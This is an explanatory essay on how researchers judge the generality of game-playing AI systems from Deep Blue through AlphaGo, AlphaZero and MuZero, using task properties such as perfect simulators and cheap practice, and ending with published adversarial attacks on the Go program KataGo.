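# How researchers judge the generality of landmark AI systems from the simplifications in their tasks

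## Generality and task simplification, with Deep Blue as the first example

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in a six-game match in New York. It was the first computer to win a match against a reigning champion at tournament speed. Deep Blue could not play checkers, although some of the founders of artificial intelligence had expected a machine that strong at chess to have something close to general intelligence.

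Later AI landmarks have raised the same difficulty. When a system beats a champion or masters a famous test, researchers have to work out how much follows for other tasks. They consider the system's generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it can do or learn to do, including tasks its makers did not prepare it for. They also consider task simplifications, which are features of a task, natural or imposed by the designers, that make it easier than the real-world problem or full game it represents. A method that relies on a simplification tends to fail on tasks without it, so listing the simplifications helps researchers roughly predict which other tasks the method will work on.

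### Why chess looked like a test of general intelligence

In the late 1950s Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote NSS, one of the first chess programs. Their 1958 paper, *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity*, argued that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor". Simon had predicted in 1957, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took forty. Simon, and later John McCarthy, another founder of the field, called chess the Drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that early geneticists found so useful. *Computer Chess*, in Dr. Dobb's, argues that the comparison is apt because chess already had an established numerical measure of human play, which programmers could use to track their own progress.

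Researchers expected a program that played chess like a champion to have all the abilities that people use to play it. In 1973 Newell listed what psychologists had found in human players: reasoning and search, complex perception and memory, planning, evaluation, redefining a situation, and several kinds of learning, including study from books. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the Google researcher François Chollet quotes this list and accepts it as a description of people, but rejects the inference that a chess program must have the same abilities. A person with these general abilities can apply them to chess, but a program can win by shortcuts that have nothing to do with how people think.

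### How Deep Blue chose a move

In 1997, Deep Blue's basic design was 45 years old. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces it to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. In this design, one function looks ahead through the possible moves, and another, the evaluation function, scores how good each position is.

A procedure called minimax combines the two. The program generates its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its answers to those replies, and so on to some depth. It scores the final positions and works backwards, taking the highest score on its own turns and assuming the lowest on the opponent's. Then it plays the move with the best resulting score.

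The number of positions a chess program must search grows exponentially with depth. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so a search six plies deep (a ply is one move by one player) covers 35⁶ positions, or about 1.8 billion. Alpha-beta pruning reduces this number without changing the answer. Once the program finds a reply that makes a move worse than an alternative it has already examined, it can skip every other reply to that move. If it tries good moves first, the total falls to roughly its square root, as though each position offered about six moves. With some further selective methods, Deep Blue effectively searched four or five moves per position, according to *The Implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov* (Simon and Seirawan, 1997).

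Deep Blue ran on a 30-node IBM supercomputer with 480 custom chess chips, according to *Deep Blue* (2002), by its builders Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu. They report that during the 1997 match it averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches, with a peak of 330 million. The Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge* gives 160,000 positions a second for Belle, the leading special-purpose chess machine of 1980, so Deep Blue was nearly 800 times as fast. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999), Hsu recalls that with Deep Thought, Deep Blue's forerunner, he had wanted to see what would happen if somebody made a Belle-class machine a thousand times faster, and Deep Blue came close to that. If a search effectively considers four or five moves per position, a thousandfold gain in speed lets it look between four and five plies deeper.

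The evaluation function recognised about 8,000 patterns on the board, such as features of pawn structure or king safety, and gave each a weight. The team set most of these weights by hand. Grandmasters helped compile an opening book of about 4,000 positions, and a database of 700,000 master games supplemented it. Stored tables gave the correct result for every position with five or fewer pieces.

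How much of Deep Blue's victory came from speed is debatable. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version in 1996, and Simon and Seirawan credit the later win to chess knowledge that the team had added. They point out that the machine's speed only doubled between the two matches, which at the branching factor they use adds about half a ply, while grandmasters who watched saw a change in the quality of its play. This evidence is weaker than a match between the old and new evaluation functions at equal speed would have been, but it does count against the popular view that Deep Blue won by calculation alone. In IEEE Spectrum's *How Computer Chess Changed Programming*, a member of the Deep Blue team takes a middle position, saying that brute force succeeded against Kasparov but that the search had many selective elements.

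The dispute over whether speed or knowledge contributed more to Deep Blue's success matters little for judging its generality. The speed came mostly from chips that could only generate, search and score chess positions, and the knowledge was specific to chess. In either case, a team that wanted a system for medical diagnosis or translation would have had to start again.

### The properties of chess as a task

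Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* classifies tasks by several properties that researchers still use to describe what a system must handle. The table lists six of them, where chess falls on each, and an everyday task that falls on the opposite side.

| Property | Chess | Everyday contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Observable or hidden | Observable: both players see the whole position | Buying a used car whose faults are under the bonnet |
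| Deterministic or random | Deterministic: a given move always has the same result | Sowing seeds, some of which never sprout |
| Discrete or continuous | Discrete: a finite list of legal moves, one per turn | Steering a bicycle, at any angle and at any instant |
| Static or changing | Static: the position waits while a player thinks | Crossing a busy road |
| Rules known or unknown | Known: the rulebook gives the effect of every move | Working a foreign washing machine with unlabelled buttons |
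| One agent or several | Several: two players with opposed aims | Doing a jigsaw puzzle alone |

A few of these entries need qualification. The board alone doesn't show whether a king may still castle, so a player has to remember some of the earlier moves. In a timed game, thinking uses up the player's time even though the position doesn't change. Whether the rules are known depends on what the player or designer knows. The washing machine, for example, has definite rules, which its manufacturer knows.

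Chess falls on the harder side only for the last property, and even then the difficulty is mild. The two players' interests are exactly opposed, so a program can plan by assuming that its opponent will choose the move that is worst for the program. That assumption does not hold in a negotiation, where both sides may gain and each must guess what the other wants.

Known rules, an open board and the absence of chance make possible a perfect simulator, a program that gives the exact result of any action, so a system can plan and practise without acting in the world. Deep Blue's search consisted of consulting such a simulator many millions of times a second. This search would have been harder or impossible without the simplifications in chess. With hidden cards, the program would have had to consider every hand the opponent might hold. Dice would have added a branch for every possible roll. If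 the actions had formed a continuous range, the program could not have listed them all. If the surroundings had changed quickly, a move chosen after a three-minute search would have been out of date. If the rules had been unknown, the program would have had no tree to search until somebody discovered what the actions do.

The size of a game's move tree also matters, and none of the six properties covers it. The Chess Programming Wiki quotes McCarthy's observation that chess programs "rely on the limited effective branching of the chess move tree". Go matches chess on all six properties but offers too many moves for Deep Blue's method. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy later drew up a similar list of properties to explain how a program mastered Go.

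### Where simplifications come from

Every simplification in the table is part of chess itself. IBM didn't add any of them, including the visible board, to help Deep Blue. Removing such a simplification means switching to another task, and any failure there may have several causes.

Designers can also simplify a task by restricting its rules. In 1956, programmers at Los Alamos had limited computing power, so they wrote a program for a chess variant on a six-by-six board without bishops. Researchers can easily test the effect of such a restriction by restoring the full game and having the program play again. Deep Blue played Kasparov under the ordinary rules of chess, so in this respect its result needs fewer qualifications than those of several more recent systems.

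A system can also get help from its interface or harness, the software around it that turns the task into input, carries out its actions and manages its memory. Deep Blue had no camera or arm, so a member of the team sat opposite Kasparov, typed in his moves and made the machine's replies on the board. This doesn't weaken a test of chess strategy, because recognizing the pieces is not what makes chess hard. In a task where perception or quick movement is a large part of the difficulty, the same arrangement would remove much of what the task was meant to test. Deep Blue also had outside help between games. The match rules allowed the team to modify the program, and they did so in response to weaknesses that earlier games had exposed, while Kasparov had to adapt by himself.

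### What exactly is general

Claims about generality are often misunderstood because the speaker and the listener have different kinds of generality in mind. A finished system is general if it can do many tasks. A learning method can be general even if each system it produces is narrow. Research knowledge is general if what people learned while building a system for one purpose helps them build quite different ones.

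Deep Blue could only play chess, but its method applied somewhat more widely. Plaat, who wrote his thesis on programs for chess, checkers and Othello, reports that they all shared an architecture of search plus evaluation. Programmers still had to supply new rules and a new evaluation function for each game, and learning played little part. Plaat arranges the methods of game-playing AI from specific to general, and this one comes at the specific end because it works directly on the structure of the particular game.

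Chollet writes that Deep Blue's builders had learned how to make a chess-playing AI, and that neither this knowledge nor the machine could generalise beyond similar board games. The team member in IEEE Spectrum agrees at least about human cognition, saying that they had solved chess by engineering, not by "digging into the essence of human intelligence". Chollet's judgement seems fair about the science of intelligence, but it is too strong if it covers everything the engineers learned, since experience with chip design and parallel computing is useful outside board games.

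### Chollet's argument that developers can buy skill

AI enthusiasts have long objected to verdicts like this one, saying that critics change the standard whenever a computer meets it. The historian Pamela McCorduck described a chorus of critics who responded to each new achievement by saying that the computer was not really thinking. Chollet replies that the critics have a point, because people and programs can acquire skills differently. No one is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it through general abilities, and the skill is good evidence of those abilities. A program can acquire the skill in other ways, so its skill is not good evidence of them. Whatever intelligence went into Deep Blue was that of its engineers, who could have applied it to many other problems. Chollet compares such a program to the ink and paper on which somebody has written a proof.

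He distinguishes two ways developers can achieve skill without generality. They can build in prior knowledge, for which his example is Deep Blue, or they can supply unlimited training data. To show how simple a system the second approach may need, he describes one that is little more than a lookup table. It stores many situations from, say, a video game, with a suitable action for each. When a new situation comes up, it finds the most similar stored one and copies the action. With a dense enough sample, such a table can play any game for which someone can generate unlimited examples. Adding entries raises its score but doesn't improve its ability to handle novelty, which depends entirely on the fixed rule for judging similarity.

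Training data are unlimited only where something can produce them on demand, as a perfect simulator does. High skill is therefore weakest as evidence of generality in tasks with natural simplifications like those of chess. Driving has no perfect simulator, and Chollet cites a finding that 30 million training situations were too few to teach a neural network to drive by plain imitation.

Chollet also claimed that the deep-learning systems of 2019 closely resembled lookup tables, though he allowed that later methods might generalise more strongly. The point about measurement does not depend on this empirical claim about the technology of its time. If added knowledge or added data alone can raise a skill score, researchers cannot judge how general a system is from the score by itself.

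### Intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet proposes measuring learning instead. He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of experience and built-in knowledge. If two systems begin with similar knowledge and practise equally long on tasks that neither knew in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. The definition needs a stated range of tasks, which he calls a scope, and for general AI he uses the range of human tasks as the reference. A system gets credit only where the test demands more than its training covered, and he calls the size of this gap generalization difficulty. For full credit, the problem must be new to the developers too, since otherwise they could have solved it themselves and built in the answer.

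To make this exact he borrows a measure from algorithmic information theory. H(s) is the length of the shortest program that produces a string of symbols s, and H(s | r) is the length of the shortest program that produces s when r comes free as an input. For a given task, let S be the shortest program that reaches the required skill in the test, B the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training, and I the system before training. Then:

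- Priors: P = [H(S) − H(S | I)] / H(S). This is the share of the solution that the system contains at the start.
- Generalization difficulty: G = H(S | B, I) / H(S). This is the share still missing from someone who has both the initial system and the perfect training-time program.
- Experience: E, the relevant and new information that reaches the system at each step of training, summed over all steps and divided by H(S).

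Each task then contributes, in outline,

value of the task × skill reached × G / (P + E),

and the intelligence of the system is the average over all tasks in the scope. Chollet also averages over the possible courses of training, in such a way that a system which reaches the required skill only some of the time gets a lower figure.

As an invented example, suppose two learners reach the same skill on a task with G = 0.5, and both start with P = 0.2. The faster learner needs experience of 0.3, so its fraction is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The slower one needs 0.8, so its fraction is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. If Deep Blue is the initial system and championship chess is the task, the system already contains the solution. P is then close to 1 and G is close to 0, so the contribution is about zero however well the machine plays.

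Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a given output. Chollet mentions computable approximations and says he is not offering the one true definition. He also sets aside other kinds of efficiency, such as in computing time or energy, which might rank two systems differently. The formula is useful in practice as a list of what a test must control: built-in knowledge, amount of practice, and novelty. He designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to control them, using 1,000 puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle demonstrates its hidden rule with about three examples, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. Of the 600 evaluation puzzles, 200 are private and so strictly held out, meaning developers can neither train on them nor study them. On this account, generality comes in degrees, an idea that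 later definitions of general AI turned into graded levels.

### Whether users should care

One objection is that only performance matters to a system's users. A chess player who wants a strong opponent has no reason to ask how the program got its skill.

Chollet grants that task performance is a perfectly appropriate measure "if and only if handling the task as initially specified is the end goal". He objects to relying on it when a system must handle situations its creators did not plan for, adapt when the task changes, or take up new work without a team of engineers to rebuild it. In those cases, optimising only for the score does harm, because developers and training procedures take any shortcut that does not lower the score. His example is Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, where winning models are often so specialised to the contest that nobody can use them on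 the real problem behind it.

A stronger form of the objection is that developers might add skill at one task after another until the collection covers nearly everything that users ask for. Chollet answers that a good score on a list of known tasks, however long, does not show what happens outside it. This is right about generality but less decisive about usefulness, since a user whose needs all fall within the list loses nothing. The practical disagreement is therefore about how much of the work people want done can be specified and rehearsed in advance. For chess, all of it can. One of Chollet's examples of the opposite case is a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot must walk into a kitchen it has never seen and make a cup of coffee, and its developers cannot list every kitchen it might face.

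## AlphaGo and its successors: which properties of Go made the task tractable

Deep Blue's method never produced a strong program for Go, in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by occupying every empty point next to it. The game is difficult partly because a typical position offers about 250 moves, some seven times as many as in chess. The evaluation function was a bigger obstacle. A chess program can roughly estimate who is ahead by counting pieces, but Go stones are all worth the same, and whether a group survives may depend on fighting still dozens of moves away.

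Computer Go improved when programmers stopped trying to write such a function. In Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, a program judges a position by playing many quick, partly random games from it to the end and counting the wins. It plays more of these games from the moves that have done best so far. Plaat, whose background was in searches that try every move, writes that the new method skipped moves by design and still worked much better in Go. Programs reached strong amateur level, but according to a University of Alberta history, top professionals could still give the best of them a three-stone handicap and win.

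### How AlphaGo combined learning and search

DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, developed AlphaGo. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) kept Monte Carlo tree search and added neural networks to guide it. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes gradually until the outputs fit the examples.

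The team began with imitation. Silver and colleagues trained a 13-layer network on 30 million positions from the KGS Go Server, where people play online. Given a position s, this policy network assigns a probability p(a | s) to each move a. Training raises the probability of the move that the human player chose, by adjusting the weights σ in proportion to a gradient:

Δσ ∝ ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂σ

The finished network predicted the human's move 57% of the time.

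A network trained in this way copies people's mistakes along with their good moves. In the second step, a copy of the network therefore improved by self-play, with earlier versions of itself as opponents. The training rule gained one factor:

Δρ ∝ z × ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂ρ

Here ρ is the copy's weights, and z is +1 if the player who made the move won the game and −1 if that player lost. A bad move in a won game gets undeserved credit, but such errors tend to cancel over many games. The resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the purely imitative one.

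The third step supplied the missing evaluation function. The improved network played 30 million games against itself, and the team trained a second network, the value network, to predict the winner from only one position in each game. When they had trained on whole games, the network memorised outcomes and judged new positions poorly, because successive positions are nearly identical and share a result.

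During a match, AlphaGo searched with the help of these networks. For every move in its search tree it stored the number of visits N, the average result Q, and the probability P that the imitation network gave the move. At each branch the search followed the move with the highest value of, in outline,

Q + c × P / (1 + N),

where c sets how much the search explores. Suppose one move has P = 0.40 and nine visits, and another has P = 0.10 and none. The second terms are 0.04c and 0.10c, so the search tries the neglected move next unless the first has a clearly better average. On reaching a new position, the program took half of its estimate from the value network and half from a quick trial game. When its time ran out, it played the most visited move. The team used the imitation network for P, although it was the weaker player, because it worked better in the search. They suggested that people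 spread their attention over a wider range of promising moves.

The rules of Go served as a perfect simulator. They made self-play possible in training, and the search used them at every step during matches.

AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other programs. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in formal games and 3–2 in faster informal ones. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1 in Seoul. Lee's 78th move, which the program evaluated incorrectly, helped him win the fourth game, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo*. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0, and DeepMind retired it.

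### Adjusting the result for hardware, data and effort

Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought a feat like the victory over Fan Hui was at least a decade away. Irpan (2016) was less surprised. He pointed out in a blog post that a 2014 network had already predicted 55.2% of expert moves, and that its developers had tried, with little success, to combine it with search. He thought the roadmap was clear and the remaining task was to make the combination fast enough.

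Just before the Lee match, the policy researcher Miles Brundage argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that observers should account for the hardware, data and effort behind a milestone before treating it as progress in algorithms. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, more than any earlier Go program on record. With a single GPU, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than its best established rivals. Extra hardware alone raised its rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000 Elo points, the difference between an amateur and a professional. A 200-point lead on this scale means winning roughly three games in four. Nobody had run the rival programs on comparable machines, so Brundage could not determine how much of AlphaGo's advantage came from better methods.

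AlphaGo also had a large collection of human games and a team of 15 to 20 people, some of whom knew Go and computer Go well. The team had put hand-crafted features into the search. Brundage would have been more impressed if DeepMind had simply applied its Atari learning program to Go and reached the same level.

He still thought the result important, as evidence that such learning methods improve with more hardware and data. But he described this line of work as "general approaches for building narrow systems", and thought it had little bearing on building general systems, which would need transfer from one task to another. He also specified results that would raise his estimate, including comparable strength from self-play alone and superhuman play in other games with the same kinds of network. DeepMind published both before the end of 2017.

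### Karpathy's seven convenient properties

In *AlphaGo, in context*, a May 2017 post, Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher at OpenAI, called AlphaGo a narrow system that combined fairly standard techniques in a new way. He wrote that it would not generalise to any problem outside Go, although its neural-network components and the people who built it would be useful on other problems. He then listed seven convenient properties of Go and rated how serious it would be to lose each one.

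| Property | What it means in Go | Karpathy's grading |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Deterministic | The same moves always lead to the same position | Surmountable |
| 2. Fully observed | Neither player has hidden information | Surmountable |
| 3. Discrete actions | The player picks from a list of separate moves | Surmountable |
| 4. Perfect simulator | The rules give the exact effect of any move | Critical, and rare elsewhere |
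| 5. Short games | A game takes about 200 moves | Somewhat problematic |
| 6. Clear evaluation, cheap trial and error | A program can win or lose millions of times | Critical, and rare elsewhere |
| 7. Large human datasets | Learning can start from recorded games | Somewhat problematic |

Karpathy applied the list to a robot for the Amazon Picking Challenge, a contest in which machines took goods from warehouse shelves. The robot's motors carry out commands imprecisely, and the commands are continuous quantities such as the force at each joint, so the task lacks properties 1 and 3. It also lacks property 2, because the robot may have to look around for an item. Physics simulators exist, but they are poor at modelling the contact forces that matter a great deal when a gripper closes on a packet. The length of an attempt depends on how the designers define an action. An attempt may be short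 if each action is "move the gripper here". If each action is a force at one joint for a fraction of a second, an attempt will take far more than 200 actions, which makes it hard for a learning program to work out which of them caused the success or failure.

A robot also cannot easily practice through millions of failed attempts, because each one takes real time and may damage the machine. Running many robots at once is expensive, and skills learned in a simulator may not carry over. No one has millions of recorded demonstrations either. Karpathy concluded that a successful picking robot would need a very different approach.

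The seven properties are not independent. Programs can play many practice games of Go largely because the simulator is small and fast, so a task that lacks property 4 will often lack much of property 6 as well. Unlike the rest, property 7 is a fact about people, who happened to play a lot of Go online and keep the records. The list also omits the opponent that self-play needs. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI explains that a copy of the program immediately exploits whatever its twin has just learned, so both have to keep improving. A program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength, whereas the objects in a warehouse don't become harder to pick up as a robot improves.

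Stuart Russell gave a similar list in an interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). In Go, the board is fully visible, the rules are known, and a game involves a couple of hundred moves with a couple of hundred options at each. A person has about 600 muscles and could in principle activate each of them some ten times a second. At that rate, a plan lasting a little over five years involves a trillion elementary actions. People manage such plans by thinking in terms of higher-level actions, such as taking a course or doing a doctorate. Russell said that AI researchers did not yet understand how a machine could acquire such higher-level actions for itself.

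Russell's account of progress follows from this list. He said that researchers who have mastered Go next ask which basic assumption about the problem they can relax while keeping the quality of the decisions, rather than moving on to chess with three queens. If they relaxed all the assumptions he named, and probably a couple more, he thought they would be approaching systems that are superhuman in the real world. He was describing a research programme and did not predict early success. Its weak point is that separate successes may not combine. Researchers may have one program that handles hidden information and another that handles continuous movement without knowing how to build one that handles both. Steven Pinker, the psychologist who shared the interview, said that to learn to make peace in the Middle East as deep-learning systems learned other tasks, a machine would need something like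 60 million similar conflicts with their correct solutions.

### AlphaGo Zero: no human games

DeepMind first removed the need for property 7, the supply of human game records. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves and learned only by self-play. It replaced AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks with a single network, and it no longer used hand-crafted features or played trial games during its search.

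The training used search as a teacher. At each position, the network proposed move probabilities p and an estimate v of the final result. The program then ran 1,600 simulations guided by these, and the share of visits that each move received gave a second set of probabilities, π. Because the search had looked ahead, π was usually better than p. After the game the program also had the actual result, z, and it adjusted the network to reduce

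(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the estimate towards the result and the second pulls the network's proposals towards those of the search. A better network makes the next search better, which in turn provides better targets for the network.

Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete* reports that the program played 4.9 million games in three days and was ready to overtake its predecessor after 36 hours. It then won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. The team also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day.

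The human game records were therefore helpful but not necessary for Go. The result is weaker evidence about tasks without a simulator, because AlphaGo Zero replaced the human data by using its simulator more heavily. The human data came from about 160,000 games, roughly a thirtieth of the number that AlphaGo Zero generated by playing itself. All the other properties on Karpathy's list still applied. The team also listed the knowledge it had kept: the rules, the scoring method, the shape of the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position does not change its value.

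AlphaGo Zero also partly addressed Brundage's objection about hardware. It played on a single machine with four of Google's specialised chips, whereas the version that beat Lee used 48. But its training required millions of games at 1,600 simulations a move, which few laboratories could have generated.

### AlphaZero: three games, three networks

In December 2017, Silver, Lillicrap and colleagues (2017) applied nearly the same procedure to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces can return to the board. The resulting program, AlphaZero, was given only the rules and reached superhuman play in both games within 24 hours. In 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It beat the shogi program Elmo 90 games to 8, with two draws, and beat a version of AlphaGo Zero at Go 60 games to 40.

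Chess programmers complained that Stockfish had played without its opening book and with an unusual time limit. DeepMind repeated the match under more normal conditions for the version of the paper published in *Science* in 2018. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish, so its network accounted for much of the playing strength that Deep Blue had gained from search speed.

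Chess and shogi share Karpathy's remaining properties with Go, so AlphaZero's tasks still had all of them. AlphaZero showed that one learning procedure, with almost the same settings, worked for games with quite different pieces and aims. Its designers no longer used the symmetry of the Go board, which chess lacks, but they still had to write the rules of each game into the program and choose how to present its positions and moves to the network.

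They also trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights. The chess network could not play shogi, and nothing it learned helped the shogi network learn faster. The learning method had become more general, but each trained system was still narrow. This meets the second of Brundage's two conditions, superhuman play in other games, but does not address his main reservation. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told Quanta Magazine he was not sure that AlphaZero's ideas would generalise easily, because games are so unusual.

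### MuZero: planning without the rules

Chelsea Finn, who then worked on robot learning at Berkeley, said in the same article that all these results came from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, added that a perfect model of an environment is very different from an estimated one, especially when the environment is complex. With its next system, DeepMind tested how much that difference matters in games.

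*Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou, Hubert and colleagues, 2020) described MuZero, which plans without access to the rules. It learns three functions instead. The first turns what the program observes into a list of numbers, the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third takes a hidden state and predicts good moves and the final result. To look several moves ahead, the search applies the second function repeatedly.

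During training, the program takes a position from a past game, uses its model to simulate the next five moves of that game, and compares its predictions with the results of the real game and the earlier searches. It then adjusts all three functions to reduce the errors. The hidden state does not have to resemble a board, so the model can leave out anything irrelevant to choosing a move.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go, while using less computation per position. The same method set a record on a standard collection of Atari games, which AlphaZero could not have played without a program that encoded their rules.

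MuZero removed the perfect simulator only from the planning, so its success need not contradict Karpathy's grading of the simulator as critical. The real game still ran outside the search. Over millions of games, it determined the outcome of every practice move, listed the legal moves in the current position, and settled who had won. Property 6 therefore still held, and the learned model had plenty of error-free data. A robot learning how soft packaging behaves has neither plentiful practice nor error-free data. MuZero did show that a program can plan without the rules when practice is plentiful, which makes plentiful practice look like the more basic of Karpathy's two critical properties.

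### How the other gradings have held up

Karpathy's judgement that the first three properties are surmountable has held up well. Libratus, a poker program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, had already handled hidden information in January 2017, when it finished $1.7 million ahead of four professionals after 20 days of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021) extended MuZero to continuous actions by having its search consider a sample of the possible actions. Antonoglou, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2022) added chance events to MuZero's learned model and applied it to backgammon. All of this work used games or simulated bodies, so the programs could still practise extensively in simulation.

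Length is still a problem in newer settings. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* (2026) compares AlphaGo with reinforcement learning in language models, where a simple method must sort out the contributions of more than 100,000 tokens, or fragments of text, in one attempt. Learning was easier for AlphaGo Zero, partly because its games were short and partly because its search produced an improved target for every move, so it did not have to learn everything from the final result.

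The most informative cases are problems outside games to which researchers have applied the method. Modern Descartes' *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* (2025) argues that Go is hard in many of the same ways as theorem proving, robotics, compilers and language-model agents, since all have vague specifications and enormous numbers of possible solutions. These problems do resemble Go in what makes them difficult, but they differ greatly from one another in how far they share the properties on Karpathy's list, which make Go convenient. For example, a proof checker can judge a formal proof exactly and with little computation, while a robot has to try an action to find out whether it works.

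Results so far follow that division. DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) treated the search for faster ways to multiply matrices as a one-player game and adapted AlphaZero to play it. For four-by-four matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, it found a procedure with 47 multiplications, while the previous best had 49. AlphaProof (2024) used an AlphaZero-style method to write proofs in a language a computer can check, and solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

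AlphaGo's method did not carry over to protein folding. In 2018 DeepMind suggested that AlphaZero's techniques might soon help there, and Quanta Magazine noted that an online game, Foldit, already scored people on the structures they proposed. But AlphaFold, the program that made the breakthrough, learned mainly from structures that biologists had already measured, and it used no self-play or tree search. Many of the people and components did carry over from one project to the other, much as Karpathy had said they would.

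### Games whose rules arrive at run time

AlphaZero's designers knew which three games it would play, but in general game playing, an older branch of AI research, designers don't know the games in advance. *General Game Playing* (Genesereth, Love and Pell, 2005) describes the competition that made this work prominent. The organisers send each program the rules of a game in a logical language. For noughts and crosses, the description would name the two players, give the empty starting board, define when a mark is legal and what it changes, and assign a score to each final position. The program has a short time to study the rules and then a fixed time for each move, with no human help.

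A program cannot come with an evaluation function for a game it has never seen. CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won the International General Game Playing Competition in 2007, 2008 and 2012 with Monte Carlo tree search, which needs only the ability to play a game to its end.

AlphaZero and CadiaPlayer are general in different ways. AlphaZero plays its games far better, but it needs engineers, thousands of chips and hours of practice to take on a new one. CadiaPlayer can begin a new game within minutes and play it passably. By Chollet's standard of skill-acquisition efficiency, CadiaPlayer deserves credit because it needs little experience and because, as he requires, the games are also new to its developers. Goldwaser and Thielscher (2020) combined the two approaches by adapting AlphaZero to rules written in the competition's language. Their program achieved competitive results but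 still had to train on each game before playing it.

The rules that the organisers send serve as a perfect simulator. The original language could describe only finite, deterministic games without hidden information, so the first four of Karpathy's properties held for every game in it. A later extension added chance and hidden cards. MuZero, by contrast, has no rules to plan with but can practise without limit. Neither line of work covers the situation of someone starting an unfamiliar job, who usually has an incomplete set of rules and little opportunity to practise.

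### The attacks on KataGo

A program can also fail to generalize within a single game. Go has far more possible positions than any program will ever encounter, and a program that plays superbly in ordinary games may play poorly in positions that rarely occur in them.

KataGo is a free Go program that learned mainly by self-play, using methods derived from AlphaGo Zero's, and it plays well above human level with enough search. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave, Tseng and colleagues (2023) trained other programs solely to beat it. They kept KataGo's network fixed, so it could not learn from its losses. The attacking programs searched as AlphaZero does, except that they used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's moves in the search tree. They trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as their win rate rose.

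Their first attacker won by inducing KataGo to pass, which can end a game, when the computer rules in use still scored the game in the attacker's favour. Go players objected that this was a technicality, since human players would have agreed that KataGo was ahead. The team then gave KataGo a defence against the trick and trained an attacker again.

The second attacker won by capturing stones. It let KataGo surround a small group of its stones with a large ring-shaped group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo's network treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. The attacker won over 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman search setting, and about 72% even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. It also won a few per cent of games against two other strong programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, without training against them. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers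 and a strong amateur player, learned the technique and, without computer help, won more than nine in ten online games against a KataGo-based program.

The attackers were not good at Go in general, and human amateurs easily beat the first of them. A related weakness appears even without a trained opponent. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added two meaningless stones to positions from AlphaGo Zero's self-play games. In 58% of the games, they found a placement that made KataGo, using a small amount of search, choose a losing move.

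KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of the cyclic kind to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested that defence and two others, in each case by training a new attacker against the defended program:

- Against the version that had trained on hand-picked cyclic positions, the new attacker won 91% of games.
- The researchers also alternated between training an attacker and retraining KataGo against it over many rounds. A fresh attacker still won 81%.
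- They built a Go program on a vision transformer, a network design that relates distant parts of the board more directly than KataGo's does. The attacker won 78%.

Some of the defences stopped the old attacks. The new attacks were mostly variations on the cyclic attack, so the programs had apparently learned to recognise particular rings without learning how to tell in general when a ring is in danger. Russell said in 2020 that human players think about whether a group is alive, and that this kind of reasoning "simply doesn't happen in AlphaGo at all". The cyclic attacks are consistent with this but do not prove it. The vision transformer result counts against the simplest alternative explanation, a flaw in one network design, and makes the positions that arise in self-play a more likely cause. Two strong copies of the same program have little reason to build large rings around each other,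 so neither gets much practice at judging them.

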